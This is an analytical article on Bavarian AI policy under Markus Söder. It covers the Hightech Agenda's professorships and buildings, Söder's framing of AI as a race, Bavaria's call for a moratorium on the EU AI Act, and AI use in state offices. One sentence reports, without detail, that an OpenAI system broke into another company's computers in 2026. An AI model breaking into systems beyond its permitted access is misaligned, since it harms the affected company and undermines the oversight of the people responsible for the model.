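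The programme also attracted AI professors from outside Bavaria. Of those appointed by 2023, 30 per cent had previously worked outside Germany and 27 per cent in other German states, though the latter were a gain for Bavaria but not for the country. The expansion of student places was also on course. By April 2023, Bavaria had added 9,200 places in computer science and AI, and the government had raised its target to 13,000 across all subjects.

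The eight new buildings Söder named in his speech have taken longer. According to the government's 2025 account, Regensburg's microscopy centre was in use and Würzburg had opened the first stage of its chemistry building. Ingolstadt's building was well advanced, and construction was under way in Passau, Augsburg and Erlangen. In Rosenheim, the contract was still being awarded. The account does not mention the centre for start-ups in Bayreuth.

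The government says the prefabricated modular buildings it added in 2020 have set standards for fast and economical construction. The state's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, examined them in a chapter of its *Jahresbericht 2026*.

Söder's other promises had mixed results. He wanted 50 hydrogen filling stations across Bavaria by 2023, and by 2025 the state had issued 23 grants for them. He also wanted the German institute of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, in Munich, but the network's first institute opened in Tübingen, in Baden-Württemberg. He promised 7,000 charging stations for electric cars, and Bavaria has done better than that, with about 13,000 public charging points by the government's count. But Bavaria would probably have got most of these without the Hightech Agenda, because the first two rounds of state grants for them came to only €8.5 million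 and drivers were buying electric cars throughout Germany.

The larger economic claims are also hard to attribute to the spending. Blume told the Landtag that about a quarter of Germany's founders in advanced technology had started in Bavaria in 2022. He praised Celonis, Personio and Lilium, three firms with roots in a training centre that LMU and TUM have run since 1998. All three existed before 2019, and Lilium, which was developing air taxis, has since become insolvent. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Munich in 2025. The new professors may have helped attract them, but Google, Microsoft and Apple had come to the city long before those professors. Showing an effect would require comparing Bavaria with a similar state that did not spend the money, but the obvious candidate, Baden-Württemberg, was also spending on AI.

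The cost is easier to see, since the Hightech Agenda created 2,500 posts, including the professorships. In March 2026 the Bavarian audit office (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof) called for a thorough review of what the state does, citing "enormous" growth in state posts and a much larger budget than in 2015 (*Der Bayerische Oberste Rechnungshof legt Jahresbericht 2026 vor*, 2026). That criticism covers the whole state administration, not just the universities. Blume had defended the programme in 2023 as investment and innovation in place of "recession and resignation". Both can be right, but the state will still have to pay for the posts in years when tax revenue falls.

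The government has less control over what the new professors study than Söder's map of cities and specialties suggests. A written question from the Landtag cited a benchmark of one third for AI safety research, attributed to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst, which now counts 134 new AI professorships, answered that it gives universities basic funding and does not single out disciplines or research projects. It said this also applies in principle to the Hightech Agenda, although the programme did set priorities among key technologies.

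## What has Söder said about AI's risks, rules and uses?

In his speeches, Söder has treated AI mainly as a race. When he presented the Hightech Agenda in October 2019, he told the Landtag that AI was the "steam engine" of the new digital world and would start an industrial revolution. He said the military arms race of the past had given way to a competition for the best brains and technological dominance, one "we cannot afford to lose".

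He supported this by saying that China alone would have invested about €150 billion in AI by 2030, while Germany planned to invest only three billion by 2025. That is a ratio of fifty to one, but the periods differ. The German plan dated from late 2018 and ran for about seven years, or roughly €430 million a year. If the Chinese total covers 2019 to 2030, it averages €12.5 billion a year, about 29 times as much. China also has some 17 times as many people, so the gap per head would be less than two to one. The German figure covers only federal money, not spending by the states or private companies.

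The Chinese figure is doubtful too. Söder gave no source for it, but it is close to the 2030 target in China's 2017 national AI plan, a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan (about $150 billion). If he took his figure from there, he compared the target size of China's AI industry with the German government's research budget. China was well ahead of Germany in any case, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

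Söder touched on safety at three points in the speech. He promised money for the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems to make self-driving cars and aircraft safer. He also promised to strengthen two centres for cyber security, which he called "an important growth market". He named the ethics of AI as a possible subject for one of Munich's new AI chairs. Apart from the ethics chair, these were plans for better products. He proposed no rules for AI and did not discuss whether it would put people out of work, though he promised further training for up to 50,000 employees in the car industry.

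### Fire, the wheel and the steam engine

Söder is a regular guest at DLD, a series of technology conferences in Munich. According to DLD's own summaries of his speeches, he cited more than €5 billion in high-tech funding when he welcomed the January 2024 conference. In September 2025 he opened a programme on Baiosphere, Bavaria's AI network, by praising the state's reputation as a centre of innovation. A third speech, in September 2024, was about climate and species protection. The summaries are a few sentences long and don't mention AI's risks or rules, which a welcome address to founders and investors would be unlikely to cover.

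In May 2026, Söder told the Landtag that digitalisation and AI were as fundamental as fire, the wheel and the steam engine put together (*Verändern, um zu bewahren*, Söder 2026). He asked who would be first to predict a person's illnesses twenty years ahead from a drop of blood, build brain chips that let paralysed people move, or put whole data centres into space. He said all of this could be real in 10 to 15 years, and that a country either took part or fell behind. He conceded that the competition was hard on everyone and said he had not started it, but he argued that staying out was the worst option.

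Söder's argument had hardly changed since 2019, but he could now cite more examples. Deutsche Telekom had put €1 billion into an AI data centre in Munich, and Bavarian universities offered more than 90 degree courses in AI. The state was also bidding to bring one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, to Schweinfurt, an industrial town that is losing its old business.

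Söder named one drawback, that new data centres consume enormous amounts of energy, and took this as a reason to build gas power stations alongside wind and solar. He also said that where old jobs disappeared, the state had to create new ones for young people, and that only technology could do that. He was speaking about the space industry, and he did not say whether he expected AI itself to destroy jobs. He gave the EU's phase-out of the combustion engine as one of the reasons jobs at car suppliers were threatened.

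Neither the 2019 speech nor the 2026 one mentions losing control of advanced AI, but that doesn't show what Söder thinks about it. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's list of policy statements, *Regierungserklärungen*, includes two more by him, from June 2024 and November 2025, and he speaks in public almost every day. He gave the 2026 speech two months before an OpenAI system broke into another company's computers and made the subject hard for German politicians to avoid.

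### The EU AI Act

In September 2025, at an AI summit held by the newspaper *Welt*, Söder called for more optimism and more money for future technologies, and favoured growth through innovation over excessive controls. This comes from a short summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *German Leaders Urge Looser AI Rules and Big Compute Investment*, so the wording is not his.

His government's position is much better documented. On 7 October 2025 Söder signed the letter that sent a Bavarian motion on the AI Act to the upper house (Bundesrat, 2025). The motion is a cabinet text rather than Söder's own statement. In it, the cabinet accepts that AI carries considerable risks for companies, citizens and society, and that these require effective regulation. But it also describes the AI Act as a brake on the economy and asks the federal government to seek an immediate moratorium in Brussels.

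Some of the complaints are technical and hard to dispute:

- The Act requires training data to be as complete and free of errors as possible, while data protection law tells companies to collect as little personal data as they can.
- A carmaker has long supply chains in which it is difficult to establish who is liable. A US software company controls its system from start to finish, so it can comply more easily.
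- A public office that develops an AI tool for its own use can find itself with all the duties of a provider.

Bavaria also made demands that went further, including a narrower definition of high-risk AI, fewer assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, at least a partial exemption for police and other security authorities, and no federal supervision of how state authorities use AI. Errors in these uses of AI can seriously harm citizens, and a moratorium would delay protection for them as well as relieve machine builders.

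Florian von Brunn, a Social Democrat in the Landtag, asked which parts of the Act the government wanted to suspend. Digital Minister Fabian Mehring (2025) replied for the government in *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* that the moratorium should cover the whole Act, and high-risk AI in particular. Taken literally, that includes the bans in force since February 2025, for example on social scoring, where an authority rates people by their behaviour. Nothing suggests that Bavaria wants to introduce social scoring, but the motion did not exempt the bans.

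The business case for simpler rules has support outside the government. In its position paper *AI Act*, the Munich chamber of commerce (IHK für München und Oberbayern) asked for clearer rules, better coordination with other EU laws and a review of the Act's basic premises. Its five demands did not include a moratorium. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act and extending the deadlines for high-risk systems. Meanwhile, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the Bundestag planned to vote on 11 June 2026 to pass Germany's implementing law, which determines who supervises the Act.

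It is unclear how much of the moratorium was Söder's idea. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's press release on the cabinet decision, *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung* (2025), quotes two ministers but not him. Eric Beißwenger, the CSU minister for Europe, called the Act in its current form an attack on Bavaria's technology-minded smaller firms. The other minister, Mehring, has since said in a Bayerische Staatsregierung release that he proposed the moratorium in May 2025, before anyone else in Germany. Söder is responsible for the policy because he let his cabinet adopt it and signed the letter, but this doesn't show how strongly he feels about it.

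### Technology companies and dependence

Söder does want Europe to regulate faster in one field, the media. In October 2026 he said at the Medientage, a media conference in Munich, that German media law reflected conditions that no longer existed and that procedures were too slow for the international media business. dpa reported that he wanted European rules on who controls access to media content, how companies pay for it and who can decide what it contains, because international technology companies were growing more powerful. "The mills in Europe sometimes grind very slowly, unfortunately," he said.

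Söder's support for platform rules is easier to reconcile with a moratorium on the AI Act when one considers whom the rules affect. Platform rules would mostly bind American and Chinese companies and help broadcasters and publishers, many of them in Munich, while the AI Act also binds Bavarian carmakers and machine builders. Söder has not given this explanation himself, and one can also defend the difference on the merits, since platforms already shape what people read while many of the AI uses in question are still new.

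Söder wanted the Hightech Agenda's start-up fund to keep young firms in German hands, so that they would not move to the US or be sold to Chinese buyers. In May 2026 he wanted Bavaria to make more of its own chips to become more independent. He said the state was supporting more than ten projects with over €700 million, which would rise to €3 billion by 2031. He also complained that China was putting pressure on Bavarian exporters with subsidies, cheap raw materials and first-class technology such as robots.

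But he does not count American companies in Munich as part of the problem. He told the Landtag that, despite justified criticism of some things happening in the US, it was important that Meta, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had their main sites or European headquarters in Bavaria. He exaggerated, since most of them run their European business from Ireland. Such offices bring jobs and attract researchers, but they do not give Bavaria a say over the models or the data centres behind them.

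Mehring has disagreed with CSU colleagues in Bavaria's coalition over licences for Microsoft software. In an August 2026 interview with the Bayerische Staatszeitung, he said he was worried about the Cloud Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data held in Europe, rather than about Microsoft itself. He drew a parallel with Germany's former dependence on Russian gas. In November Bavaria began working on IT with Schleswig-Holstein, which has been replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, according to idowa's *Schleswig-Holstein und Bayern kooperieren bei IT-Lösungen* (2026).

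### Mehring's guardrails

Mehring has said far more than Söder about AI's risks, and his tone has changed. He belongs to the Free Voters, so his statements aren't evidence of Söder's views. In January 2025 he called for less "German Angst" about risk and complained, in a release from the Bavarian state government, that Europe was tying its own shoelaces together before the starting gun. A few months later he said Europe's only new AI rule should be to make no new rules until it had harmonised the existing ones.

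He kept to this position at first after the OpenAI break-in. In idowa's interview of 22 July 2026, *Fabian Mehring setzt bei der KI Innovation über die Angst vor Risiken*, he warned against basing policy on Hollywood scripts. He wanted "intelligent rules" and no standstill, and thought Bavaria had to be among the leaders to avoid falling behind.

By October he was stressing safety. "Whoever drives at the front in AI must also help build the guardrails," he told the *Augsburger Allgemeine*, as quoted in idowa's *Mehring warnt* (2026). He described AI agents, systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks without human help, as a disruptive leap, not just a software update. He said anyone who creates new possibilities has a duty to understand the risks and control them. On the same day he brought AI companies together with experts in science and ethics for a safety summit.

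This was a real shift for a minister who had mocked German fearfulness 21 months earlier, but it is less clear that his policy changed. The report mentions no rule that he wanted and no money for safety research, and a summit is not binding. Still, a member of Söder's cabinet had said publicly that making AI controllable was a task for Bavaria. Söder had not said this in either of his two major technology speeches.

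### AI in state offices

Söder announced in January 2024 that he wanted to use AI in public administration and to cut posts. In Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales' *Mehring sieht KI als „Gamechanger für den modernen Staat“* (2024), Mehring immediately welcomed the AI plan as a way to reduce bureaucracy and cope with the shortage of skilled workers. In BBB's *Ministerpräsident kündigt Stellenstreichungen an* (2024), Rainer Nachtigall, the chairman of the civil servants' association, said Söder had the order backwards and that the state should first improve its procedures, partly with AI, so that it needed fewer people.

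In May 2026 Söder said there would be 1,000 fewer posts by 2028 and 10,000 fewer by 2040, with teachers and police officers exempt. He said the state needed to be leaner and more efficient, and did not mention AI in that passage. Mehring gave the *Staatszeitung* a different reason. He said some 15 million baby boomers would retire in Germany within ten years, and that AI was a last resort for when there was nobody left to hire, not a tool for cutting staff. If he is right, many of the posts would be empty anyway, and what matters for citizens is whether the software can do the work by then.

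So far, most staff use AI as an office assistant. Since October 2024 every state employee has had access to BayernKI, which is separate from the research computers of the same name in Garching and Erlangen. It runs on a language model comparable to ChatGPT and helps to draft letters, summarise documents and translate, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Landratsamt Regensburg startet Pilotprojekt zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*. It can save clerks time every day, but it does not decide applications.

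Mehring's evidence for larger savings comes from pilot projects in youth welfare, housing benefit and district offices. He said that processing times there had fallen from hours to minutes and that the offices needed clearly fewer staff. He gave no figures for the number of cases, the error rate or the time employees spend checking results. As the responsible minister, he also has an interest in the projects' success, and pilot projects tend to start with the most suitable procedures.

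In 2025 parents submitted nearly 18,000 online applications for the childcare benefit, which the office then processed on paper. Other services may have the same problem. Mehring did not dispute the paper processing when an interviewer raised it. He likes to describe Bavaria as the German champion in digital administration, but he called it something of a one-eyed man among the blind and said that AI could only work where the whole procedure was digital. Three months earlier, Söder had told the Landtag that 88 of Germany's 100 best municipalities for digital services were in Bavaria. Both accounts can be true, because a ranking of online forms does not measure how offices process the applications.

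Such a benefit also probably does not need AI. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI für die Verwaltung?* (2025) argues that "AI" has become a vague word onto which administrations project their hopes for automation, and recommends considering ordinary rule-based software as well. Such software suits a benefit with fixed conditions because it applies them the same way every time and can show how it reached the result, which a language model cannot reliably do.

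The state does not have a full list of the AI systems in its offices either. Mehring told von Brunn that the AI Act did not require one and that compiling it would cause unjustifiable bureaucracy. In the same answer, he said the government had identified no system that might fall under the Act's bans. Without a full list, it could have missed one. The government has, however, published guidelines on AI for authorities and their staff, and it offers all state and municipal employees an online course that covers the prohibited uses.

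### Investment first

There is a good case for Söder's emphasis. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) assessed a federal deal for more Nvidia chips in light of Europe's lag behind the US and China. They thought the deal sensible but no replacement for European hardware and software, and saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications. Bavaria has been paying for roughly this kind of work in cars, medicine and robotics. A German state cannot license AI models or inspect a laboratory in California, but it can hire professors. If Bavaria ever wants to test AI systems, it will need people who understand them, and it would have few without the money Söder spent.

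Söder can be criticised for funding AI with very little attention to its risks. By 2025 the science ministry had invested roughly the planned €360 million in AI. When von Brunn asked how much of the state's AI spending had gone into safety, the government could identify only €55,347, which the justice ministry had spent on security research for an AI platform. The true total must be higher, since most ministries do not count safety spending separately. But the government cannot steer spending it does not count, and Söder set numerical targets for much else in the programme.

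A state has somewhat more power over the rules than the argument for investment suggests. In the Bundesrat, Bavaria asked for a halt to the AI Act. Von Brunn also asked whether the Bavarian government planned a centre for trustworthy AI, with what budget and by when. The government replied that the federal law on responsibilities was not finished yet, and gave no budget or date.
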